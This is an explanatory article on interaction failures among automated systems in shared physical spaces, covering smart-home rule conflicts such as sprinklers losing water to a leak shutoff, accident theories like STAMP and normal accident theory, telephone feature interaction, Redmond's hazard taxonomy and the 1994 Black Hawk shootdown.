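# Interaction Failures Among Automated Systems in Physical Spaces

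## Interaction failures and software errors

An interaction failure is a hazard or accident that arises from the joint behaviour of two or more systems and cannot be attributed to any one of them alone. It can occur wherever automated systems share a physical space, as devices do in a home, driverless cars on a street, or robots in a warehouse or hospital corridor. People can be harmed even when each machine works as its maker intended, because the normal operation of one machine disrupts another. Safety engineers have formal classes for such hazards and several theories of how accidents happen when no part is broken. Interaction failures differ from software errors, in which a program departs from its specification, but the two often occur in the same accident.

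### The sprinkler and the water main

A standard example in research on connected homes involves two automation rules, short programs that issue a command when a sensor detects an event. One rule opens the fire sprinklers when a detector senses smoke and the temperature is high. The other closes the water main when a moisture sensor detects water on the floor. *Soteria* (Celik, McDaniel and Tan, 2018) uses this pair to demonstrate a program that checks home automation software for unsafe behaviour, and *MAVERICK* (Mazhar, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the sequence of events in detail.

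Suppose a fire starts in the kitchen. Smoke reaches the detector, the temperature passes the threshold, and the first rule opens the sprinklers. Water falls on the fire, spreads across the floor and eventually reaches the moisture sensor, so the second rule closes the water main, as it would for a burst pipe. The sprinklers are still open, but no water comes out and the fire keeps burning. Both rules have met their specifications, because the first requires only that the sprinklers be open when there is smoke and heat, and the second only that the main be closed when there is water on the floor.

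The example is hypothetical. Ordinary home sprinklers do not wait for a signal from a smoke detector. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Fire Sprinkler Safety for Homeowners*, sustained heat melts or breaks a small trigger in the sprinkler head, and only the heads closest to the fire open.

The water supply half of the example is realistic, though. The City of Seattle's *2018 Seattle Residential Code* (2018) allows sprinklers to share pipes with the taps. It forbids any valve that would cut off a sprinkler, except the shutoff for the whole water system, which is the part of the plumbing where automatic leak detectors operate. Moen, which makes such a detector, tells installers to put it on the main supply line but never on a fire sprinkler system. The insurer Chubb states in *Proper setup for flow-based water leak detection* that sprinklers must branch off upstream of the leak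 shutoff "to eliminate interference".

### Basic terms

In a handbook on hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss if surrounding conditions are bad enough. In the house, the hazard is a sprinkler system with no water. An accident is an event that causes harm, such as the fire injuring someone or destroying the kitchen. Leveson and Thomas separate the two because designers control only part of what leads to an accident. The designer of a home system cannot prevent every fire but can make sure the sprinklers have water.

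A component failure occurs when a part stops meeting its specification, as would happen if the main valve rusted shut. A software error occurs when a program departs from its specification. Celik and colleagues found one in an open-source smoke alarm program, which stopped the siren moments after it started, although there was still smoke.

Interfaces are the defined connections over which systems pass signals, data, material or energy. The radio link between the moisture sensor and the home's control hub is an interface, and so is the pipe that feeds the sprinklers. No interface carries information about a fire or a leak between the two rules, but they affect each other through the shared water supply and through water running over the floor. The water on the floor is a physical channel, which is a quantity in the surroundings through which one device affects another without a defined interface.

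A controller is a person or machine that issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it. Each of the two rules acts as a controller when it runs, and so does a resident who turns the main valve by hand. A controller's commands depend on its process model, which is the information it holds about the process and its surroundings. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare teaching notes on hazard analysis, states that accidents often occur when the process model is wrong, and it counts an incomplete model as a flaw too. The leak detector's model in Soteria is incomplete in this way. It has four states, because the floor is either wet or dry and the valve is either open or closed. During the fire, the model's information about the floor and valve is correct, but none of its states includes a fire.

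The interaction failure in the house occurs when two controllers with accurate but incomplete process models issue commands that are each correct on their own terms but together leave the sprinklers without water. The MIT notes list "conflicting control actions" as a possible cause of unsafe behaviour, separate from component failures and delays in feedback. Krishnamurthy, Colbert and McDaniel, who worked on another checking program for homes, likewise name buggy apps, bad interactions between apps, and device failures as separate sources of danger.

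### Comparison with software errors

The silent siren and the dry sprinklers involve the same smoke alarm app, but a programmer can trace only the siren fault to a specific place in the code, where the program returns to its silent state too early. For the sprinklers, Mazhar and colleagues say that the right response is to ignore the flooding and put out the fire first, but neither product ever included that order of priority, so neither program contains a mistake about it.

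Testing the smoke alarm by itself will reveal the siren fault, but not the other one unless the tester happens to add a leak detector. Celik and colleagues checked 65 apps for SmartThings, Samsung's home automation platform, against 35 safety and security properties. Nine apps violated ten of the properties when analysed alone. When the researchers analysed apps in combination, they found eleven violations that no app had shown in isolation. They analysed program code, so these are conflicts that could happen rather than ones that did happen in people's homes.

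Reading automation rules one at a time may not reveal how they interact. *SHACR* (2026) describes an apartment entrance with a cleaning schedule, a rule that registers when someone is present, and a rule that unlocks the front door for convenience during the day. Each looks sensible, but the cleaning sets off the motion sensor, the second rule registers a person, and the third unlocks the door.

Repair is less clear-cut. Correcting the siren code removes the siren fault from every house that installs the update. A change to one product can also remove an interaction failure, but it usually has a drawback. If the maker of the leak detector disabled the automatic shutoff, the sprinklers would keep their water but the house would lose its protection against burst pipes. An exception for fires would require information from a smoke detector that another company may have made. Chubb's solution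 is to change the plumbing and leave both products as they are. Blocking a command can also create a new hazard. Ozmen, Celik and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* that a safety tool that stops a door from unlocking while the residents are out could do harm if the house is on fire.

Many software errors recur whenever the program receives the same input, though some do not, especially those that depend on the exact timing of events. Interaction failures tend to be harder to reproduce because they also depend on the building. The failure in the sprinkler example depends on where the moisture sensor sits, which way the floor slopes, and how long the fire lasts. Ozmen and colleagues note that moving a portable heater away from a temperature sensor weakens its effect on the sensor, so an interaction found earlier may disappear and a new one may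 appear elsewhere. A manufacturer who installs the same two products in a laboratory may never see the fault that a customer reports.

Finally, the smoke alarm's developer can see the entire siren fault, whereas perhaps nobody can see the entire sprinkler fault. Mazhar and colleagues consider a house in which the fire rule runs on the home's own platform and the leak rule runs on IFTTT, a separate online service whose rules users cannot inspect or modify in detail. Each company has access only to its own rule. The integrator, meaning whoever combines separately made systems into a working whole, is best placed to notice the conflict. In a home this is often the resident, but Ozmen and colleagues, citing earlier user studies, report that residents usually do not know what their apps' interactions can lead to.

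An interaction failure can be treated as a software error when a specification covers the whole system. Celik and colleagues wrote down the requirement that the sprinklers must run when there is a fire, and a program could then show that the two apps together violate it. An integrator who writes a specification for the whole house can therefore treat the conflict as a design error in the house. Most homes and streets have no such specification, however. The distinction between interaction failures and software errors is useful mainly because it shows whether any existing document and manufacturer already cover the problem.

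The two kinds of fault often occur together. In a single house, a software error could silence the siren while the leak detector caused the sprinklers to run dry, and the silent siren would make the dry sprinklers much more dangerous to anyone asleep. Component failures combine with interactions in the same way. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose ventilation was meant to remove smoke if a battery malfunctioned. When a battery did malfunction in 2013, the unit that powered the ventilation controls also shut down, so the valves could not move and the smoke had no effective way out. An investigator who examined only the battery would have missed the ventilation failure.

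### What physical surroundings add

Two programs on one computer affect each other through files, memory and messages, and an analyst can in principle list all of these. Machines in a room also affect each other through heat, motion, sound and light. Ozmen and colleagues emphasise that these effects do not appear in program code. For example, one app may turn on a heater and warm the room until another app opens a window, but the first app's code does not mention the window. Effects can also add up, as when an air conditioner and a clothes dryer together make enough noise to trigger a sound sensor. Sensors also do not identify the source of what they measure, so a motion sensor may give the same reading for a burglar and a robot vacuum cleaner.

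Leveson and Thomas describe an interaction failure on Washington State ferries. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. On the ferries, the cars were moving with their engines off, so the device disabled them. Drivers could not get them off the ships, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks arrived.

Physical processes also take time, so a correct command can come too late or too early. The MIT notes describe a chemical reactor in which a computer must open a cooling valve within a certain number of seconds after a catalyst begins to flow, because a delay would be hazardous. Sprinklers must run for a minimum time to be useful. For houses that draw water from a well or tank, the Seattle code requires enough water to run the sprinklers for seven minutes in a small one-storey home and ten minutes in a larger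 or taller one. A leak detector that closed the main after three minutes would stop the water in less than half the required time.

Inertia makes timing even harder. A heated room stays warm after the heater switches off, so the window may open when the heater is no longer running. A moving vehicle needs some distance to stop, even if the brake command comes immediately.

Some actions also cause damage that cannot be undone in the way that data can often be restored from a backup. Reopening a valve does not repair a burnt kitchen. In a related result, Mazhar and colleagues prove that no general procedure can determine in every case whether some sequence of commands would return a connected home from an unsafe state to a safe one. They add assumptions about the home to avoid this limit, which is reasonable for a working tool but does not solve the general problem. The harm may also fall on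 bystanders, such as neighbours, who never bought or agreed to any of the machines.

### Stopping as a safe state

Engineers often design a machine to return to a safe state when something goes wrong, and in many cases that means stopping. This works for a power saw, but it works less well when other machines need the space or resource that the stopped machine is holding. The leak detector's safe state is a closed water main and the sprinklers need an open one, so no valve position is safe for both. The rental cars on the ferry had also stopped as their designers intended.

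Driverless cars raise the same problem on a larger scale. When an automated vehicle can no longer handle the driving, regulations require it to seek a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over or stopping. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress that this condition is only the least risky state available at that moment and may not be safe, depending on where the vehicle stops. They collected nearly 30 reasons a vehicle might stop this way and found that the rules give few details on how it should get moving again. Under European Union rules, a vehicle may leave the condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. Kröger and Brettin's list includes traffic jams and objects on the road, so one stopped vehicle could cause another to stop.

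Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, point out that the practice of stopping rests on the assumption that everything around the vehicle can adapt to a stationary obstacle. They accept that stopping makes sense after a mechanical fault or when bad weather degrades the sensors, but they also collected incidents from news reports and public records in which the assumption did not hold. In 2023, for example, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach, clustered in the traffic lanes, and could not clear the road. These incidents show that stopping can cause harm, but not how often it does or how many crashes it has prevented. Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, reports that the US road safety regulator has since identified a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering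 with emergency crews.

### Scope

The subject is harm that results from machines acting on each other, directly or through their surroundings. It includes people where they are one of several controllers. In an example from Mazhar and colleagues, a resident closes the water main by hand for maintenance and forgets to reopen it, and a later fire sets off sprinklers that have no water. Injuries caused by a machine's own defect, with no other controller involved, fall outside the subject, as do deliberate attacks. Much of the research on homes comes from computer security and concerns a hypothetical burglar who sets off an interaction on purpose, but it is still relevant because, as Ozmen and colleagues acknowledge, the same interactions can result from ordinary mistakes in how people install and configure their apps.

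## Theories of accidents without a failed part

Safety engineering developed mainly to deal with parts that break, so much of it helps little when an accident happens with every part working, as when a leak detector in a house shuts off the water to a fire sprinkler. Since the late 1970s, sociologists and engineers have developed other explanations of accidents, and telephone companies independently encountered a version of the same problem. The explanations differ on whether such accidents can be prevented, and there is some doubt about whether they need a separate theory.

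### The reliability view

On the reliability view, an accident results from a chain of failures. A part breaks or a person makes a mistake, which causes another failure, and so on until someone gets hurt. Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014), in *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, list the usual ways engineers try to break the chain: preventing particular failures, putting barriers between events, or redesigning the system so that several failures must coincide before harm follows. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Engineers often express it as the mean time between failures.

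The case for redundancy is based on arithmetic. Suppose a cooling pump fails to start once in a thousand attempts. If the plant has a second pump that can cool it alone, it loses cooling only when both fail, which happens about once in a million attempts (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), provided the two failures are independent.

Failures of safety devices are often not independent. When a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released toxic gas in 1984, the vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts, refrigeration system and alarms were all out of action. It would have been almost impossible for them all to fail independently at the same time. Leveson and Stephanopoulos trace the failures to common causes, chiefly financial pressure, which led the company to cut maintenance, hire less qualified staff and switch off some of the devices.

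The psychologist James Reason extended the chain to people who were nowhere near the accident. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) describes disasters as a conjunction of many factors, "each one necessary but singly insufficient", and traces many of them to errors made long before the emergency. In what became known as the Swiss cheese model, a system has several layers of defence, each with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The holes are still defects, though, and an inspector who examined only the leak detector would not find one.

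The reliability view works well for physical parts. According to *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004), models based on chains of events work best when the failure of one or more physical components causes the hazard. Valves rust and relays stick at rates that engineers can measure, and designers can plan for these failures. On old railways, for example, a weight pulled the signal arm to "stop" if its control cable broke.

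More reliable parts do not help when the harm comes from what the parts do while they are working. A more reliable leak detector would shut off the sprinklers' water more reliably, and a backup detector would be another device that could shut it off. Leveson gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed in 1999. According to the investigators' explanation, its legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was normal and expected. The software was required to treat such a signal as a touchdown, so it switched off the engines while the lander was still in the air. In this account, both the legs and the software met their requirements.

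### Normal accident theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent because they combine interactive complexity with tight coupling.

Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned and unexpected interactions between parts. The online essay *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes Perrow's definition, in which components interact "outside the normal production sequence, either by design or not by design". AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary from a US health agency, explains that Perrow meant systems where no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will do. Tight coupling means there is "no slack or buffer or give between two items", in Perrow's words, so a change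 in one directly affects the other. The kitchen fire involves both properties. Water on the floor links the sprinklers to the leak detector in a way that neither maker planned, and the sprinklers run dry as soon as the main closes because they have no supply of their own.

Perrow reasoned that parts will always fail from time to time. In an interactively complex system, small failures can combine in ways that confuse the operators, and in a tightly coupled one, the effects spread before the operators can work out what is happening. The "normal" in his term "normal accident" refers to the nature of the system, not to how often accidents occur. A *Book Review* on Ohio University's website quotes his comparison: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once."

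Perrow argued that extra safeguards do not solve the problem, because they add parts and connections that can interact in more ways. Princeton University Press's summary of his book *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes another case at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build a complex, tightly coupled system if an accident in it would be catastrophic.

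Dulac and colleagues agree that the two properties increase risk but call the conclusion too pessimistic. They mainly object that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. A designer can instead make a system simpler by replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one, removing unnecessary connections, or shaping plugs so that nobody can join the wrong wires. Chubb's plumbing advice is one such remedy, since a separate sprinkler branch removes the coupling without adding a device. Dulac and colleagues also point out that designers can limit harm without a complete list of causes, for example by providing lifeboats, which are useful whatever makes a ship sink.

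Dulac and colleagues disagree with Perrow less than it first appears. They accept that nobody can usually predict every accident scenario in a complex system, and Perrow's claim is about systems that remain complex and tightly coupled. Designers choose such systems because they often do more or run more efficiently, so the disagreement depends largely on how far simpler designs can replace them. Dulac and colleagues believe that simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but they support this with examples rather than a count of cases.

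Researchers who studied "high reliability organisations" also disagreed with Perrow, citing air traffic control and aircraft carriers as complex, tightly coupled operations with very few accidents. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) describe these researchers as the other prominent sociological school on safety. They reply that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the airspace into sectors, restricting handovers between them, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. If this is right, the good record of air traffic control fits Perrow's view that complex, tightly coupled systems are prone to accidents, but also suggests that such systems can be made safer.

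Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers can learn from industrial disasters. They argue that people usually knew of the risks but did not act on them. They call it a misconception that disasters result from interactions nobody could have foreseen. Bhopal fits their description, because an audit two years before the gas release had noted safety devices that did not work.

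Perrow's normal accident theory also concentrates on accidents that result from failures, as Dulac and colleagues note. It explains how small failures can grow into large accidents, but the kitchen fire can happen without a failure in either product.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built a theory that covers accidents in which no part fails. In STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a system is safe as long as its behaviour stays within limits called safety constraints. For example, a reactor must stay below a certain temperature, and a train must not open its doors between stations. Accidents happen when the controls on a system do not enforce these constraints. A component failure is one way this can happen.

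Leveson distinguishes passive from active controls. For example, a passive control on a high-power outlet routes the circuit through the door that covers the outlet, so opening the door breaks the circuit and nobody can touch a live outlet. An active control needs a sensor to detect the open door and a controller to cut the power before someone reaches inside. Active controls are more flexible and can work over long distances, but they create many more ways for parts to interact.

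An active control forms a loop. The controller sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve or motor, which changes the process. A sensor measures the result and sends the measurement to the controller, which updates its process model before issuing the next command. A thermostat's process model contains little more than the current temperature and the target. According to Leveson, any controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it.

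When a controller's model of a process differs from the actual process, the controller may issue an unsafe command, omit a necessary one, act too early or too late, or stop a correct action at the wrong time. The Mars lander's model recorded a landing that had not happened. Feedback can also mislead human operators. At Three Mile Island and in other major accidents, operators saw a signal that a valve had moved when it had not, because the indicator showed only that power had reached the valve.

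When several controllers share a process, each one's model must agree with the process and with the other models. Drawing on Jacques Leplat's research on workplace accidents, Leveson identifies two arrangements that cause difficulty. In an overlap area, two controllers influence the same object, as the fire rule and the leak rule both influence the water supply. In a boundary area, they control neighbouring processes. Leplat described an iron and steel plant where accidents were frequent at the boundary between the blast furnace and transport departments. The signal that showed transport workers the state of the furnace stayed broken because each department was waiting for the other to repair it.

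Leplat also cited a study of the steel industry in which 67 percent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas of shared activity, although these were a small part of all work areas. This suggests that sharing work adds risk, though the shared jobs may have been more dangerous anyway.

Protective devices can conflict in the same way. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance when an unforeseen reaction produced gas. The liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, so an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep the liquid out. Closing the line also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. According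 to Leveson, the safety devices worked as designed until the vessels burst.

Kroll and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They hold that good benchmark scores for accuracy, robustness or alignment are necessary, but that these scores measure only the model, which is one component, and do not establish that the system around it is safe.

STAMP's breadth is also a weakness. An investigator can describe almost any accident afterwards as a case of inadequate control, so accident reports that fit the theory are weak evidence for it. A better test is whether methods built on it, such as STPA, find hazards that other methods miss.

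### The overheated reactor

Leveson's standard example of an accident without a failed part comes from a batch chemical reactor in England. Leveson and Stephanopoulos describe a computer that controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser that removed heat. It was programmed to respond to a fault anywhere in the plant by leaving all the controls at their current settings and sounding an alarm.

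One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the controls where they were. Catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low as the reaction produced heat. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

Leveson and Stephanopoulos state that no component failed, but an earlier account casts doubt on this. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz described the incident in October 1981 in a company newsletter, the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*. He wrote that the operators checked the gearbox, found the oil level normal and concluded that the signal was false, by which time the reactor had overheated. Some part of the sensing equipment had therefore probably failed.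 However, a true signal would have had the same effect, because the program would still have held the controls. The example therefore supports Leveson's argument, although it is not a pure case of an accident without a failed part.

Holding the controls steady is reasonable when a plant is running steadily but dangerous halfway through a change. Kletz blamed "faults of analysis". The team had done a hazard study of the plant, but they treated the computer as a black box and did not ask how it would respond to each possible fault at each stage of a batch.

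Leveson derives the requirement that the program lacked, starting from the need to keep the temperature below a limit. Once the designers decide to control the temperature with a condenser, water must flow whenever catalyst enters the reactor. Once they give control of the valves to a computer, the program must keep the water valve open whenever the catalyst valve is open. Read literally, even this rule would not have prevented the accident, because water was flowing, but too slowly. The program needed a requirement specifying how much water the reaction would need and when.

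### Feature interaction

Telephone companies ran into interaction failures after they computerized their exchanges. The computers let them sell subscribers extra features, each a piece of software that changed how a call proceeded. By the 1980s, engineers had found that features that worked well alone interfered with each other, and they named this the feature interaction problem. The term later spread to other products, including cars.

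Call waiting and call forwarding are the usual example. Call waiting plays a tone when a second call arrives during a conversation, so that the subscriber can switch to it. One form of call forwarding sends calls to another number when the line is busy. If a subscriber has both features, a second call triggers both, but they require different outcomes. Unless someone has decided which feature takes priority, the result may depend on the order in which the exchange runs them.

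A company that sells both features can settle that conflict with a priority rule, but conflicts between subscribers are harder to settle. Suppose Ann has blocked calls from her telephone to Carl's number. She rings Ben, who forwards his calls to Carl, and the exchange connects her to Carl. Her blocking feature checked the number she dialled, and Ben's forwarding feature sent the call where he wanted it to go.

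The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of features. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n features, so 20 features form 190 pairs, and the 65 home apps that Celik and colleagues checked could form 2,080. If larger groups are included, the number of combinations is 2ⁿ − n − 1, which leaves out the empty set and the single features. For 20 features, that is 1,048,555. If each test took one minute, an engineer could test all 190 pairs in just over three hours, but testing every combination would take almost two years without a break. A twenty-first feature would add only 20 pairs but roughly double the number of combinations.

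These figures count combinations, most of which are harmless. An engineer who knows which features act on the water main can ignore combinations that do not affect it. This is harder in a physical space, where a heater and a window can affect each other even though no program links them. Checking only pairs is also not enough, because the apartment door that unlocks during cleaning does so only when three rules are active together.

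### The missing requirement

If a gap in the program's requirements explains the overheated reactor, then perhaps every interaction failure results from a missing or wrong requirement in some component. Engineers would then need better requirements and would not need a separate category for these failures.

This objection has considerable merit, because after an accident someone can nearly always write the requirement that would have prevented it. The lander's software should have ignored signals from the legs until the craft was close to the ground, and the leak detector should not close the main during a fire. Leveson attributes most software-related losses to errors in requirements, and defines failure in relation to a requirement, so "nothing failed" may mean only that nobody wrote the requirement down. The boundaries of a component are also debatable. *Perrow's `System Accidents'*, a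 commentary from the German research group RVS, notes that the interface between two parts can itself count as a part of the system. A badly designed interface would then be a faulty part.

The objection largely succeeds for the reactor and the lander. A single organisation could change the program or the equipment around it, and the questions Kletz recommended would probably have exposed the reactor's problem. Calling these cases interaction failures helps engineers see where to look for the mistake, but it was still a mistake in a design that somebody was responsible for.

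In a home, the missing requirement may be nobody's responsibility. A change to the leak detector, the plumbing or the home's platform could remove the hazard, and whoever is in charge of each can reasonably expect someone else to act. Something similar happened on a larger scale at Lake Peigneur in Louisiana, where an oil rig was drilling near a salt mine that ran under the lake. The online encyclopedia entry *Normal Accidents* describes how the lake drained in seven hours. The operators of the rig and the mine did not understand how their operations affected each other and did not communicate adequately, and afterwards each party blamed the others.

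This reply is limited because ownership of a requirement can change. A building code or contract can assign the missing requirement to someone, and violating it is then an ordinary defect. Seattle's restriction on valves that could cut off a sprinkler already does this for part of the plumbing. If ownership were all that separated interaction failures from ordinary defects, they would be gaps in the division of responsibility that codes and contracts could close.

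A component may also lack the information it needs to meet a requirement. A leak detector that cannot detect fires cannot, on its own, keep the main open during a fire and still do its own job, regardless of who is responsible for the requirement. The requirement therefore applies to two products and the connection between them. It can be split into one requirement for each product only after someone has studied the two together.

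Makers also cannot write specific requirements for products that do not exist yet. This weakens the objection but does not refute it, because makers can still take general precautions, such as having a device announce that it is about to close a valve.

The objection is therefore mostly right about causes but less useful for prevention, because engineers who check each product against its own requirements will not find a requirement that is missing from every product's list. If a plant has one owner, the owner can have the whole plant analysed. In a house or on a street, someone first needs the authority and information to analyse all the systems together.

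## Classes of interface and coordination hazard

Safety engineers use hazard records to describe problems, such as a leak detector that can cut off a house's fire sprinklers, in a form that other people can act on. Under the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, each record covers the hazard, the accidents it could cause, the level of risk, the possible remedies and the ones chosen, the evidence that they worked, and a formal acceptance of any remaining risk.

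The risk rating combines severity and probability. Severity runs from 1, which includes any accident that could kill someone, to 4. Probability runs from A, for events likely to happen often, to E, for events so unlikely they may never happen, and F means the hazard has been eliminated. The dry sprinklers would rate 1 for severity. If the engineer judged the event unlikely but possible during the life of the house, its probability would be D. Under the standard, 1D is "Serious", the second highest of four risk levels. Moving the sprinklers to their own branch of the pipe, upstream of the leak shutoff, would change the D to an F. A warning label would not, because the standard doesn't count training or warnings as eliminating a hazard.

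Nobody can fill in such a record before noticing the hazard, and classifications of hazards exist mainly to help people notice them.

### Redmond's taxonomy

*A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* (Redmond, 2007), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, classifies the hazards that arise when independently operable systems work together. Its main case was missile defence, but the classes also apply to civilian machines. Redmond reasoned that engineers are more likely to find hazards if they know which types can exist.

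The taxonomy first separates single-system hazards from emergent hazards. A single-system hazard, such as a faulty brake controller in a warehouse robot, comes from one system alone and can occur whether or not that system is working with others. An emergent hazard arises from the combination of systems, and no single system accounts for it. Redmond divides emergent hazards into integration, reconfiguration and interoperability hazards.

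Integration hazards result from joining systems together. Redmond divides them into interface, proximity and resource hazards, and estimates that they make up the vast majority of hazards, but gives no count to support this.

An interface hazard occurs when a failure or partial performance in one system passes to another over a defined interface and causes an accident in the second system. Suppose a hospital lift stops several centimetres below the floor but signals to a delivery robot that it is level. The robot drives in, tips over and injures a passenger. The fault may be harmless in the system where it starts. It can also pass through a third system or combine with a fault from elsewhere.

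A proximity hazard also involves one system harming another, but through a physical channel, such as heat, moving objects or electromagnetic radiation, rather than a defined interface. This can happen even when both systems are working normally. For example, infrared light from one warehouse robot's depth camera could confuse the camera of a nearby robot, so that the second robot fails to detect a worker's foot. How close the systems must be depends on the effect, since radio interference reaches much further than the heat of a rocket engine.

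Resource hazards come from sharing something limited, and Redmond describes two forms. In a shortage, the systems' combined need exceeds the supply. If too many drones share a radio band, for example, one may lose its link to its operator and keep flying uncontrolled. In a conflict, there is enough for everyone but two systems receive the same part of it, as when an automated air traffic system assigns two aircraft to the same airspace.

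A reconfiguration hazard results from a change in the combination of systems, and exists only during the change and for a short time afterwards. The usual cause is lost information about a system's state. In Redmond's example, one command centre puts a missile into maintenance mode, and a second centre without this information takes over and tries to launch it. The same could happen in a warehouse if the computer directing the robots failed while a technician was repairing one of them. A backup computer without the maintenance record might send that robot on a job.

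Interoperability hazards occur when one system misinterprets another's command, response or data, even if neither system has failed. Redmond points out that some systems measure direction from true north, others from magnetic north and others from due east. If a traffic service told a delivery drone to fly on heading 0, meaning north, and the drone measured from east, it would fly at a right angle to its assigned path. Units of the same product can also misread each other if only some have received an update.

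Replacing one system in a combination can change the hazards considerably, even if the combination still does the same job. A homeowner who switches to another brand of leak detector may therefore need to repeat the whole analysis.

The classes overlap. The failure in the kitchen fire is a proximity hazard because water reaches the moisture sensor across the floor, and a resource hazard because the two devices make incompatible demands on the same water supply. The overlap matters because Redmond expected each class to need its own method of analysis, and developed a search technique only for interface hazards. That technique follows faults across defined connections, so it would probably miss the water's path across the floor.

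### Whether combinations add new accidents

Redmond claims that combining systems creates new hazards but no new accidents, or "mishaps" in military usage. If Mᵢ is the set of accidents that system i can have and Hᵢ is the set of its hazards, the claim for a combination of n systems is:

M = M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ … ∪ Mₙ

H = H₁ ∪ H₂ ∪ … ∪ Hₙ ∪ E

Here E is the set of emergent hazards. Redmond argues that an accident requires some system to release energy unsafely, and that connecting systems adds no new source of energy. For example, a warship can fire a missile at the wrong target through its own error. If an aircraft supplies the target's position, an error in the aircraft can also cause the same accident. Redmond adds that the probability can change greatly, so an accident that was almost impossible in one system becomes fairly likely in the combination.

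The dry sprinklers are consistent with the claim, because the accident was possible before anyone installed a leak detector. A blocked pipe could also leave sprinklers without water during a fire.

A swimming pool with two chemical pumps is harder to classify. One pump adds a chlorine solution and the other adds acid. Either liquid can burn skin if it spills, but it takes both to produce chlorine gas, which can poison swimmers. This can happen if the water stops circulating while both pumps keep running, because the liquids can then meet before the water dilutes them.

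Redmond could reply that exposure to a dangerous chemical was already on the list for each pump. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on how broadly the analyst describes accidents. The Department of Defense counts any unintentional death, injury or damage as a mishap. No combination could add a new mishap under a definition that broad, so the claim is true but uninformative, but it is false if the analyst uses a narrower category such as chlorine poisoning.

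The claim is still a helpful starting point, because an analyst can take the known accidents of each product and ask how the other products could cause them. A separate check should cover things that are dangerous only in combination, and accidents that get worse when many happen at once. For example, ten stopped robotaxis can block a neighbourhood, while one blocks only a lane.

### The Black Hawk shootdown

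On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters were patrolling a no-fly zone with support from an AWACS, an aircraft whose crew tracks and directs others by radar. Redmond uses the shootdown as a real example of an interface hazard. In Redmond's account, the AWACS crew had identified the helicopters as friendly but reported them to the F-15s as unidentified. The radio link was a defined interface, and through it a failure in one aircraft caused an accident in another.

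*Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives a different account, in which the AWACS crew knew that the Black Hawks were in the area but the F-15 pilots did not. The pilots twice reported aircraft they could not identify, and nobody told them about the helicopters. According to Leveson, a controller answered the first report by saying that there was nothing on the radar at that position. After the second report, another controller confirmed that he could see something there but did not mention that it might be friendly.

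The pilots then had to identify the helicopters by sight. GAO found that each pilot made a single pass, at a speed, height and distance that made him unlikely to see their markings. The lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi helicopters, and the other pilot, who had been unable to identify them, did not tell him so.

The failure at the interface was therefore a missing message rather than a wrong one. Redmond's definition covers this because it includes partial performance. However, people made the decisions at each step, and nearly all the equipment worked as intended. Leveson identifies one possible exception, the electronic system that a fighter uses to send a coded query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. The helicopters were using the code for flights outside the no-fly zone, and the head of the Air Force inquiry concluded that this was why the F-15s received no answer. GAO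 found that conclusion wrong. Investigators never fully explained why a second, more secure query received only a momentary friendly answer.

The helicopters disappeared from the AWACS radar when they flew among mountains, and a controller removed their symbol from the display about a minute after the F-15s reported entering the zone. This also resembles a reconfiguration hazard, because information about the helicopters was lost just as new aircraft arrived. The F-15s used anti-jamming radios whose signals not all the Army's helicopters could receive, and the helicopter crews never heard the F-15s' message. Engineers would normally call that an interoperability problem, but it falls outside Redmond's definition, which requires a message to be misinterpreted.

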